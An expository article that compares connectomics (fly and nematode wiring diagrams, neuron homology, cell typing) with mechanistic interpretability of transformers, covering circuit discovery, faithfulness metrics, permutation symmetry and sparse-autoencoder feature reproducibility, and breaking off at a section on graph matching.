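# Comparative connectomics and the comparison of circuits in artificial neural networks

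## Wiring diagrams of brains and circuits in AI models

Comparative connectomics is the systematic comparison of connectomes across individuals, sexes, developmental stages or species. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or nervous system and the synapses through which they pass signals to one another. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger, related field in AI research. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of the inner computations of neural networks and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Its researchers look for circuits, small parts of a model that carry out a given behaviour, and some of them now ask whether two models contain the same circuit. Biologists have asked such questions about nervous systems for longer. How much of their experience applies to AI models depends first on what each field has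 available to compare.

### How a connectome is made

One example of the procedure is the mapping of the brain of an adult female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. A team chose one brain from those of several seven-day-old flies, cut it into thin sections and photographed each section with an electron microscope. Each pixel is 4 nanometres wide, and the sections are 40 nanometres apart. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) turned those images into a connectome.

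The team first realigned the stack of images, since thin sections fold, tear and stretch. A neural network then traced the boundaries between cells, and software joined the enclosed areas from section to section into three-dimensional segments, each meant to be one neuron. Automated segmentation can fuse two neurons into one segment (a false merger) or cut a branch off its neuron (a false split), and people have to find and repair both errors. Proofreaders from fly laboratories and professional teams, along with players of an online reconstruction game, spent about 33 person-years on this work. To check the results, the team proofread 826 neurons again. The existing reconstructions agreed with the corrected ones at 99.2% by volume, on a score that penalises missing and surplus pieces alike.

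In a separate step, a program written by another group detected about 130 million synapses, marking each as a pair of points, one on the sending side and one on the receiving side. A pair is useful only if both points fall inside proofread neurons, which leaves 54.5 million synapses between 139,255 neurons. Proofread neurons contain 93.7% of the sending points but only 44.7% of the receiving points, because most receiving points sit on thin twigs that proofreaders did not systematically reattach. Raising the 44.7% to 50% would require checking more than 700,000 additional fragments.

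The nodes of the resulting network are neurons, and an edge from neuron A to neuron B consists of all the synapses from A to B. The edge's weight is the number of these synapses. Most edges have fewer than ten synapses, and the heaviest has more than 2,400. Dorkenwald and colleagues count only edges with at least five synapses, which leaves about 2.7 million edges, while a companion analysis of the fly's visual areas found a threshold of two appropriate. Some large fly neurons have compartments that work somewhat independently, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that perhaps the nodes should be these compartments rather than whole neurons.

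The map omits electrical synapses, which couple two cells directly, because they are not visible at this resolution. The images also do not directly show whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. The team infers this by statistically predicting which neurotransmitter each neuron releases and applying the rule of thumb that acetylcholine excites and that GABA and glutamate inhibit.

### From one worm to comparisons between species

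The first connectome was that of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A Cambridge group led by John White and Sydney Brenner traced it by hand over about fifteen years, combining data from several worms, and published it in 1986. It remained the only complete connectome for almost three decades. A connectome of a newly hatched fly larva's brain, with about 3,000 neurons and half a million synapses, was published in 2023. One of an adult female fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, followed in 2024. By 2025, two groups had reconstructed a fly's entire central nervous system, including the brain and nerve cord, one from a male and the other from a female.

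Martijn van den Heuvel, Edward Bullmore and Olaf Sporns introduced comparative connectomics under that name in 2016. They defined it as the quantitative study of how brain networks are similar and how they vary across species, with the aim of discovering general principles of nervous system organisation and identifying what is specific to each species' connectivity. They compared network topology, the overall pattern of connections. In *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics*, Barsotti, Correia and Cardona (2021) describe a wider and more detailed programme of mapping the synaptic wiring of all or part of a nervous system and comparing it with another connectome, which may come from a different species, genotype or stage of life. They hope to recover the basic neural architecture that goes with each animal body plan, and to find cases of convergence, in which distant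 lineages evolved similar circuits independently. For example, squid, fish and insects all chase moving prey, but nobody yet knows how similar their pursuit circuits are.

At the imaging speed they assume, a quarter of a cubic millimetre of tissue takes 151 days, so a full cubic millimetre would take about twenty months of continuous imaging. For that reason they recommend small animals and free-living hatchlings, such as those of pygmy squid and tiny lizards. Slow imaging also means that comparative connectomics has few specimens, often one per sex or species. Before researchers can compare two connectomes, they must match the nodes. They do this using each neuron's position, shape, molecular markers and developmental origin, or its connections alone.

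### What a transformer is made of

Most current work on circuits in AI concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$, with some rescaling left out, as

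$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in.

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads running in parallel. Each head compares a query computed at one position with keys computed at that position and earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights. It then uses these weights to mix information from those positions and adds the result to the stream. Heads are the parts that move information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block works on each position separately, passing the stream through a wide layer of hidden units and adding the result back.

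Every component adds its output to a running sum, so each one in effect receives the separate contributions of all the components before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which every component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied ever since, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 edges in it. Some researchers use other levels of detail, with individual hidden units or features as the nodes. Features are directions in the model's activity that stand for a property of the input.

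A few authors explicitly compare AI models with brains. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) treats attention heads as the counterpart of cortical regions and builds a head-level connectome that researchers can use to pick out candidate circuits. The analogy is with coarse maps of large brains, where each node is a region of many cells, so it does not imply that a head resembles a neuron.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit in a model as a subgraph whose components and connections jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. Neuroscientists use the word similarly, for a set of connected neurons that does a particular job.

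### Indirect-object identification

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In this task, called indirect-object identification (IOI), the model has to produce whichever of two names is not the subject of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects and gave the resulting sentences to GPT-2 small. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The task remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the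 same model, probably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other word, not just the other name.

Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. Doing this for any of three heads in the later layers caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy whatever they attend to, so the team called them Name Mover Heads. In a separate test of copying, each of the three put the attended name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

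Tracing the circuit further back showed that four earlier heads, called S-Inhibition Heads, steer the Name Movers by lowering the attention that "John" receives. These four depend in turn on heads that detect that "John" has already occurred. Together, the heads implement an algorithm that lists the names, removes the repeated one and outputs the remaining name.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, two of which complicate it. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the logit of the right answer. Backup Name Mover Heads contribute little until the regular Name Mover Heads are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three regular heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

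### How researchers find a circuit and test it

The basic tool in this work is activation patching: run the model on one input, overwrite the activity of some component with its activity on another input, and see how much the answer changes. In the notation of Barez and colleagues the importance of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

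Here $f(x)$ is the model's output, $M$ is a score such as the logit difference, and the second term comes from the same run with the activity of $S$ replaced by $\tilde h_S$. Path patching makes this replacement along a single connection, so only the chosen receiver gets the altered signal. Wang and colleagues used it for their backward trace.

Ablation is the broader term for switching a component off. One way is to set its activity to zero, but later components may rely on its usual level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the component's activity with its average over the sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences share, such as the information that a name is due at this point, and removes the information about which name.

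Tracing a circuit by hand is slow. Conmy and colleagues describe the usual workflow as three steps: choose a behaviour, with a dataset and a score; choose how finely to divide the model; then patch repeatedly to remove everything unnecessary. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step. It starts with the whole graph and works from the output towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from a corrupted input that lacks the crucial information, then compares the model's predictions with the original ones. If the mismatch grows by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

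ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate:

$$s_{ij}(x) \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_{ij}} \cdot \left(h_{ij}^{\text{clean}} - h_{ij}^{\text{corrupt}}\right).$$

The first factor measures how steeply the score responds to the signal on the edge from $i$ to $j$. The second is how much that signal differs between the clean and the corrupted input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges at once, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores. Because the method uses the slope at only one point, it can miss nonlinear effects and interactions between edges.

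A candidate circuit then has to pass tests. One can remove it and see whether the behaviour suffers (necessity), or remove everything else and see whether the behaviour survives (sufficiency). Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness in the second way. Their circuit alone gave a logit difference 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. They also saw why that number cannot settle the matter. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. Either would pass for the whole explanation. Their completeness test therefore asks that the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ stay alike under damage:

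$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big| \ \text{should be small for every } K \subseteq C,$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference and $K$ is the set of heads knocked out of both.

The IOI circuit passed the completeness test for random choices of $K$ and for whole classes of heads, but a deliberate search for bad cases found sets with a gap of 3.09, nearly the entire effect. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, and only the knockouts showed that it was incomplete. The original paper reported these results, so the most famous circuit in the field is known to be incomplete. This seems to be normal, as Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

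The tests can also disagree. *CircuitKIT* (2026) applied one discovery method to several model families, with two tasks for each, and obtained twelve circuits. Measured by patching, the circuits looked equally good, and all recovered at least 0.91 of the behaviour. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero, scores ranged from 0.24 for IOI on Google's Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for the same task on Microsoft's Phi-2. All twelve still beat random subgraphs of the same size, so the low score on Gemma doesn't mean that discovery failed entirely.

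### Observed wiring and selected circuits

Comparing the two procedures suggests a contrast, though this is an inference from the two literatures and not a finding of either. The edges of a connectome are observations. Some are wrong, but they are wrong about something that exists in the tissue. Members of the fly consortium once noticed that the cells around an asymmetric brain structure were on the wrong side, and discovered that the entire image set was a mirror image. Better images will likewise recover more of the missing twigs, whatever the map is used for.

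A connectome does not show what a circuit does. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the pathways from the ocelli, three simple eyes on top of the fly's head, to the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Neurons along the way receive inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the one on the other side. From this the team proposed that the circuit rolls the head and body to bring the ocelli towards the light. This is a good hypothesis, but it needs an experimental test. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) urge interpretability researchers to borrow from neuroscience, and they repeat the standard caution that the complete wiring of *C. elegans* did not by itself explain how the worm behaves.

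Anyone who has an AI model's file can read every weight exactly, record all the activity on any input and intervene wherever they like. No connections are missing, whereas a brain reconstruction can lose the fine twigs of neurons. But the file doesn't identify which components make up the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Researchers have to select them, and the selection depends on the procedure they use.

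Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how it is measured. They retested the published IOI circuit by removing edges instead of whole components, patching in activity from single sentences instead of averages, and ignoring the distinction between token positions. The published score was 87%, but some of their variants scored above 100% and others below zero. Averaging the percentages for each sentence also gave a substantially higher score than taking the percentage of the averages.

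The second experiment by Miller and colleagues is harder to attribute to a flawed measure. They used tiny transformers compiled from a known program, so the true algorithm was not in doubt. In one of them, the edge from the input to an attention head carries only one useful signal, the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. If its signal is instead replaced with the one from another input, the positions are preserved and the edge does not count. There are therefore two correct circuits for the same known program. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until somebody fixes the ablation method and the score. These are toy models, but the ambiguity is unlikely to disappear in larger ones.

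Connectomes have thresholds too, and the five-synapse rule is as much a choice as ACDC's $\tau$. The five-synapse rule mainly screens out false detections, so better images would make it less necessary, though it also favours connections that are probably stronger and that recur across individuals. A model circuit has no measurement error to screen out, so its threshold sets how small an effect the researcher is willing to ignore. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), moving to the next threshold up or down changed the size of the circuit two- to threefold, while its measured performance changed by at most 5.5 percentage points. The number of edges in a circuit therefore depends largely on the analyst's choice of threshold.

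*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists the threshold as one of eight settings that together specify a discovery run: the objective, the kind of ablation, the corrupted inputs, the score, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, the random seed and the granularity. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds that replacing the examples with others that have the same meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) calls this variability a measurement problem.

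Because of this contrast, a connectome should be compared with a model's complete graph, including all its weights, and a model circuit with a circuit in the brain. Neuroscientists also have to identify brain circuits within the wiring by argument and experiment. Comparing a fly's connectome with the IOI circuit would match a whole network with part of another.

The complete graph of a model's components is uninformative because the architecture determines it before training. Two models with the architecture of GPT-2 small have the same 156 components and the same 32,000 edges. They differ only in their weights, so an edge can be present in one and absent in the other only after someone has chosen a cutoff. In flies, by contrast, the existence of a contact between two neurons is already a finding. Comparing single hidden units in models is also difficult because the units within a layer can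 be reordered, along with their weights, without changing what the model computes, so unit 212 in one model need not correspond to unit 212 in another.

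## What makes two neurons, or two model components, the same

Matching the nodes of two connectomes means identifying which neurons correspond. Biologists distinguish several senses of "correspond" because different senses support different conclusions.

Homology is sameness of parts due to descent from a common ancestor. A human arm and a bat's wing are homologous, although humans and bats use them differently. Convergence is similarity that arose independently, as in the wings of bats and butterflies, whose last common ancestor had no wings. Two parts are functionally similar if they do the same job, whatever their origin. Whether parts count as homologous or convergent can also depend on how they are described. The wings of bats and birds are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly.

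The same distinctions apply to single neurons. *C. elegans* and the predatory roundworm *Pristionchus pacificus* have evolved separately for about 100 million years. In *Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species*, Cook, Kalinski and colleagues (2025) identified a type of neuron called URB that is homologous in the two species despite differences in its structure and apparent function. In *C. elegans*, it appears to be sensory, with a long dendrite that reaches the nose. In *P. pacificus*, it has no such dendrite, and its axon contacts the head muscles, as a motor neuron's would.

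Cells that are not homologous may also do the same job. In *C. elegans*, the left and right ASE taste neurons respond to different substances. Hong, Riebesell and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of neuronal anatomy and circuitry in two highly divergent nematode species*, found signs that *P. pacificus* lacks this difference, and speculated that a second pair of neurons, ASG, helps the animal tell dissolved substances apart. Homologous genes can also be active in cells that are not homologous. The gene *odr-7* is active only in the neuron AWA in *C. elegans*, but its counterpart in *P. pacificus* seems to be active in two other neuron types and inactive in AWA.

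### How biologists recognise a neuron

To identify the twelve pairs of neurons in the main chemical sense organ of *P. pacificus*, Hong and colleagues compared the position of each neuron's cell body, the route of its axon, the shape of its sensory ending, its uptake of fluorescent dyes, and its connections to the next layer of neurons. Some cells were easy to identify. One has a cluster of finger-like projections that most of the other nematodes they considered also have. Another is the only one of the twelve whose axons cross the midline and overlap, as those of AWC do in *C. elegans*. No single criterion worked for all twelve. The table of proposed matches lists no supporting feature for the cell matched with AWA, which was named by elimination.

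Cell lineage could settle such cases. Within a nematode species, embryos divide in a nearly invariant pattern, so biologists can trace each neuron back to the fertilised egg. Cook and colleagues could not find a neuron called AVH in *P. pacificus*. Video recordings of developing embryos showed that the cell that would have given rise to AVH dies one division too early, so the neuron is missing and not just unrecognised.

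Flies have too many neurons for anyone to do this cell by cell, but their neurons come in families. About 120 stem cells in each hemisphere produce most of the central brain, and each typically makes two groups of neurons, called hemilineages. The fibres of each hemilineage run together in a bundle. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) assigned 88% of the central brain's neurons to 183 hemilineages. The number of neurons in a hemilineage differs by only about 3% between the left and right hemispheres. Two neurons with similar connections do not count as the same type if they come from different hemilineages or release different neurotransmitters.

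### Pairing by wiring, then comparing the wiring

Connections help to identify a neuron. But if a researcher pairs the neurons of two brains so that their connections agree as well as possible, and then reports that most connections are conserved, the pairing has partly produced that result. The pairing may also hide the most interesting changes, because a neuron that has lost its old partners will be paired with whichever cell now has them.

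The 2019 worm study has a mild form of this problem. Hong and colleagues used connections as one of their criteria for matching neurons, then compared the wiring of the same cells. For the neuron matched with ASI, connections are the only positive evidence in their table, and the cell fails to take up two dyes that ASI absorbs in *C. elegans*. Hong and colleagues had low confidence in this match and in the one for AWA. The connection between ADF and AUA helped to identify both neurons, and Hong and colleagues then reported it as conserved. Both neurons also have anatomical evidence, so the matches are probably right, but that one connection adds little to the case for conserved wiring.

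Cook and colleagues assigned homologies without using synaptic connections. They looked first at the relative position of the cell body, then at symmetry (whether the cells come in sets of two, four or six), the size of the cell body, the number and direction of its branches, and distinctive structures such as a hump in the axon of the neuron AIY. If doubt remained, they used the exact path of a branch through the surrounding fibres and the swellings along it. The neuron URB looked so different in the two species that they identified it by its position and by ruling out every other cell in its cluster.

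They also swapped the earlier study's identifications of ASE and AWC, mainly because of axon shape and reporter-gene evidence. This correction changes the comparison for every connection those cells make.

Even this procedure does not make the pairing fully independent of the wiring. A neuron can form synapses only with cells it touches, and Cook and colleagues found that the amount of contact between two neurons predicts whether they connect. Using a fibre's course to settle a doubtful identity therefore also uses some information about its likely partners. The pairing still depends on the wiring much less than if neurons were matched by their synapses, and cell-body position, the first criterion, is mostly unaffected.

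### Cell types as predictions

For larger brains, the usual unit of comparison is the cell type. The hemibrain, which preceded the whole-brain fly connectome, is a connectome of about half the brain of a different female fly. Researchers sorted its neurons into 5,235 types by shape, then used connections to split some of these further. About 90% of the types were new, and they were based on one hemisphere of one animal.

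Schlegel and colleagues reasoned that if a type is real, both hemispheres of the second brain should contain a distinct group of cells with the same properties. They tested the 5,235 types based on shape because they could re-identify only 14% of the finer, connection-based types. They warped the hemibrain neurons into the coordinates of the whole brain, scored how similar in shape each was to the neurons there, and checked the candidate matches by eye. They then used the shared labels from this first round to compare connections across the brains and resolve harder cases.

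Schlegel and colleagues found 2,920 hemibrain types (56%) unambiguously in the second brain. Another 664 (13%) matched after merging or splitting, and 1,651 (32%) could not be reidentified. This was surprising, because they estimated that 99% of individual hemibrain neurons have a close look-alike in the second brain. So the second brain had similar neurons, but many could not be divided into the same types. If several similar types lay side by side, a neuron in the second brain might resemble members of two of them, and its neighbour members of a third. Part of the failure arose because some hemibrain neurons are cut off at the edge of the imaged block, but the team thinks most of the missing types are not repeatable from one fly to another.

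The hemibrain team had split types when in doubt, expecting that others could merge them later, but merging was not enough. Schlegel and colleagues retyped 897 neurons of the fan-shaped body, a region involved in navigation, without using the old labels. They obtained 114 types where the hemibrain had 146, and a third of the new types mixed members of several old ones. Even an expert who has only one brain to look at may be unable to tell a consistent difference between cells from a quirk of the individual.

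They therefore propose defining a cell type as a group of neurons that each resemble a group of cells in a different brain more closely than they resemble any other cell in their own. In practice, they cluster the neurons of three hemispheres together and look for the smallest clusters that contain cells from all three in roughly equal numbers. The type AOTU063, for example, has six neurons in each hemisphere, all alike in shape. When clustered by their connections, these neurons form two groups, each with equal numbers from every hemisphere, so the type should probably be split. Most of the hemibrain's connection-based splits, which came from a single dataset, failed this kind of test.

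Comparison across brains determines how finely to divide the cells. It does not pair neurons one to one, since none of the six AOTU063 cells has to correspond to a particular cell in the other brain. Schlegel and colleagues recommend using at least three hemispheres, because the two sides of one brain can share quirks. In 25 hemilineages, they checked types derived from the two sides of one brain against a third hemisphere from the other fly. About 70% of these types held up with at most some merging or splitting.

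### Why neuron 512 has no counterpart by position

Hidden units in an artificial network have no location comparable to that of a cell body. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, write an ordinary layer as

$$\mathbf{x}_i = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_i\mathbf{x}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i),$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i-1}$ is the activity of the previous layer, $\mathbf{W}_i$ holds the weights, $\mathbf{b}_i$ holds one constant for each unit, and $\sigma$ is a function applied to each unit separately. Now put the units of every hidden layer in a new order. If $\pi_i(a)$ is the old number of the unit that now stands in place $a$ of layer $i$, the new weights and constants are

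$$\mathbf{W}'_i[a,c] = \mathbf{W}_i[\pi_i(a),\,\pi_{i-1}(c)], \qquad \mathbf{b}'_i[a] = \mathbf{b}_i[\pi_i(a)].$$

Reordering the hidden units in a layer doesn't change what a neural network computes, as long as the rows of that layer's weight matrix and the columns of the next layer's are reordered to match. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orderings, and an MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden units. Attention heads in the same layer can also be reordered, because the model adds up their outputs.

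A label such as "neuron 512" gives only a unit's location in the model file. When two models start training from different random weights, chance largely decides which unit takes on which role. This limits the analogy between two training runs and two worms of one species. Worm development assigns each role to a cell with a known position and ancestry, whereas a training recipe sets the number of units but not their roles.

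In a fine-tuned copy of a model, neuron 512 started out as neuron 512 in the original, so the two have a common ancestor in a fairly literal sense. As with URB, that remains true even if one of them later takes on a different role. Independently trained models have no such ancestor, so if they contain similar parts, "convergence" is the better term. This use of the biological terms is an inference from the two literatures, but it distinguishes cases that the phrase "the same neuron" would conflate.

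Sharma and colleagues describe a way to check whether units still correspond by number. Mix the weights of networks $A$ and $B$ in varying proportions, and measure how far the error rises above what the two endpoints would suggest:

$$\sup_{\alpha\in(0,1)} \ell\big(\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B\big)-\alpha\,\ell(A)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(B).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Mixing two independently trained networks usually raises the loss sharply, because it averages unrelated units. Reordering one network's units well can remove much of this rise, called the barrier. Two networks copied from a partly trained parent and then trained separately can have almost no barrier even without reordering, if they split late enough. Earlier work that Sharma and colleagues cite puts the point before which a split leaves a large barrier at about 3% of training for a small image classifier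 and 20% for a larger one. Fine-tuning normally starts from a finished model, so numbering should usually remain a good guide to which units match, although these experiments were on image networks.

Depth is the closest thing a unit has to a position, and it is only approximate. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two code-writing models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, on 58 elements of Python grammar. The signal specific to these elements was clearest around layer 19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek, so comparing layer 19 in both models would miss the correspondence.

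### Heads, neurons or features

Attention heads are convenient units because they are few and belong to the model itself. Each head's attention weights on a given text also form a token-by-token table, which can be compared across models that divide text in the same way. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small GPT-style models repeatedly from different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights, with 50 runs of most designs and five of GPT-2 small. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention tables in the same layer of each of the other runs, then averaged the similarities.

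In an eight-layer model, the average stability of attention heads was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. When heads could be matched across layers, most still matched best with a head at a similar depth, though less reliably in the middle of the model. Longer texts lowered the stability scores. Heads were less reproducible than the residual stream they write to.

A high score does not by itself identify a head. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers closely resemble others in their own layer, while those in middle layers are more distinctive. A first-layer head may therefore closely match a head in another model and be nearly as similar to another head in its own layer. By the standard of the fly study, that match is weak evidence of which head is which. A middle-layer head with a score of 0.70 could be easier to identify if it is much less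 similar to the other heads in its own layer.

Single neurons are also part of the model itself, but many are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Two neurons could match on one of these and differ on the rest. Wilam instead compared sets of neurons. Each set contained the neurons that were active in every one of many varied prompts containing a given grammatical element, such as a `for` loop. Because the elements come from the grammar, the comparison works for any model with MLP blocks. It matches the sets by role, so a neuron in one model need not have an individual counterpart in the other.

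Features promise units with clearer meanings. The usual way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that takes a model's activity $\mathbf{h}$ and reconstructs it from a small number of active features:

$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Because the dictionary comes from a separate network that the researcher trains with its own random seed, two analyses of the same model may produce different features. Researchers therefore have to check whether a feature recurs across analyses of one model before asking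 whether two models share it.

### Do features recur across seeds?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. Because features can be reordered just as hidden units can, they computed the best one-to-one pairing between the two SAEs' features, once using the directions each SAE reads from and once using those it writes to. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 unrelated ones).

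Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other. Many of these features were still easy to interpret. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity but should not be taken as a list of the features the model truly uses.

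Later results vary widely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, with matches in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, with matches in at most 5%. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that only 1.1–3.9% of features matched between seeds in three models of one to two billion parameters.

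Much of this spread probably comes from how the dictionaries were trained. Borobia and colleagues used only 1.5 million tokens of text, while Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of data directly by comparing dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although the smallest run reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the largest. So good reconstruction is not evidence that someone else would find the same features. Features also recur less in larger dictionaries, as Paulo and Belrose found, and in dictionaries that allow more features to be active at once.

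More data does not entirely remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features levelled off at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries converge on the same features if four conditions hold. The most demanding is identifiability, which requires every optimal dictionary to contain the same features, apart from their order. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example in which this condition fails. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 from nearly every seed. They also recovered the plane, but used different directions to represent it each time. The unstable features in GPT-2 behave similarly, in that the region they jointly span recurs across seeds but their individual directions do not.

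Shared seeds can also produce agreement. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection, all started from the same seed, and that an earlier success in matching features between layers of a model probably depended on this. The same concern applies to one of Borobia and colleagues' results. They also compared a model with a pruned copy, in which they had set some of the weights to zero, and at low levels of pruning 50–80% of features typically matched. Pruning the model therefore appeared to change its features far less than changing the SAE's seed did. But they used the seed-0 dictionary as the reference for these comparisons, so if the pruned model's dictionary also started from seed 0, some of the agreement may come from the shared seed.

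### Could the cell-type definition define a feature?

The fly definition is easy to apply to features. A feature type would be a group of features that are each more similar to features in another dictionary than to any other feature in their own. None of these SAE studies uses quite this rule, but Borobia and colleagues come closest, requiring two features to be each other's best match across dictionaries and to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Instead of using a fixed threshold, the fly definition compares a feature's similarity to its match with its similarity to other features in its own dictionary, which would help with near-duplicates. If one dictionary contains two very similar features for legal citations and another divides the same material differently, a fixed threshold may accept a match that the fly definition would reject, or would accept only for the pair as a group.

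With only two dictionaries, however, the definition is too lenient. If both were the same size and made up of random directions, the feature most similar to any given one would be in the other dictionary about half the time, because half the candidates are there. With $n$ random dictionaries, the chance that a feature has a closer match in every other dictionary than in its own is about $1/n$, which is one in three for three dictionaries and about 1% for 96. Requiring the match to be mutual lowers this chance further. The advice to use at least three hemispheres therefore applies even more strongly to dictionaries. It is also easier to follow, since another dictionary takes computing time while another fly connectome takes years of work. Fly neurons also have a position, a shape and a lineage that can be used to check whether a match is due to chance. For features, the closest equivalent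 is Paulo and Belrose's requirement that the reading and writing directions agree.

A control with an untrained model suggests that recurrence reflects something real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automated descriptions of the features could still score well. Recurrence is a less reliable guide to importance. In the trained GPT-2, removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But Borobia and colleagues found that features with close matches after pruning mattered no more than features without them, and Bali and colleagues found that less stable heads tended to be more important in the deeper layers they studied.

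The fly study can help decide what to do with the features that fail. Schlegel and colleagues combined 7% of the hemibrain's cell types into composites because the cells recurred but the divisions between the types did not. The equivalent for an unstable group of features would be to treat the region they span as one unit instead of counting its directions separately.

The comparisons so far involve several dictionaries for one model. Feature directions from two independently trained models cannot be compared directly, because each model has its own internal coordinates. Schlegel and colleagues could warp one brain into the space of another. For models, the nearest substitute is to run both on the same text and compare when their features are active. This creates a circularity like the one in the worm study, because researchers who pair features by the words they respond to cannot then count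 that shared response as a finding. Similarities in the connections between features could still be a finding, as long as the researchers did not use those connections to pair the features.

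## Finding the correspondence by graph matching

Anatomists can pair the roughly 300 neurons of one worm with those of another by eye. The brain of a fly larva has ten times as many neurons, and at that scale a computer can propose pairs from the connections alone. This technique, called graph matching, looks for the pairing of two networks' nodes that makes their connections agree best.

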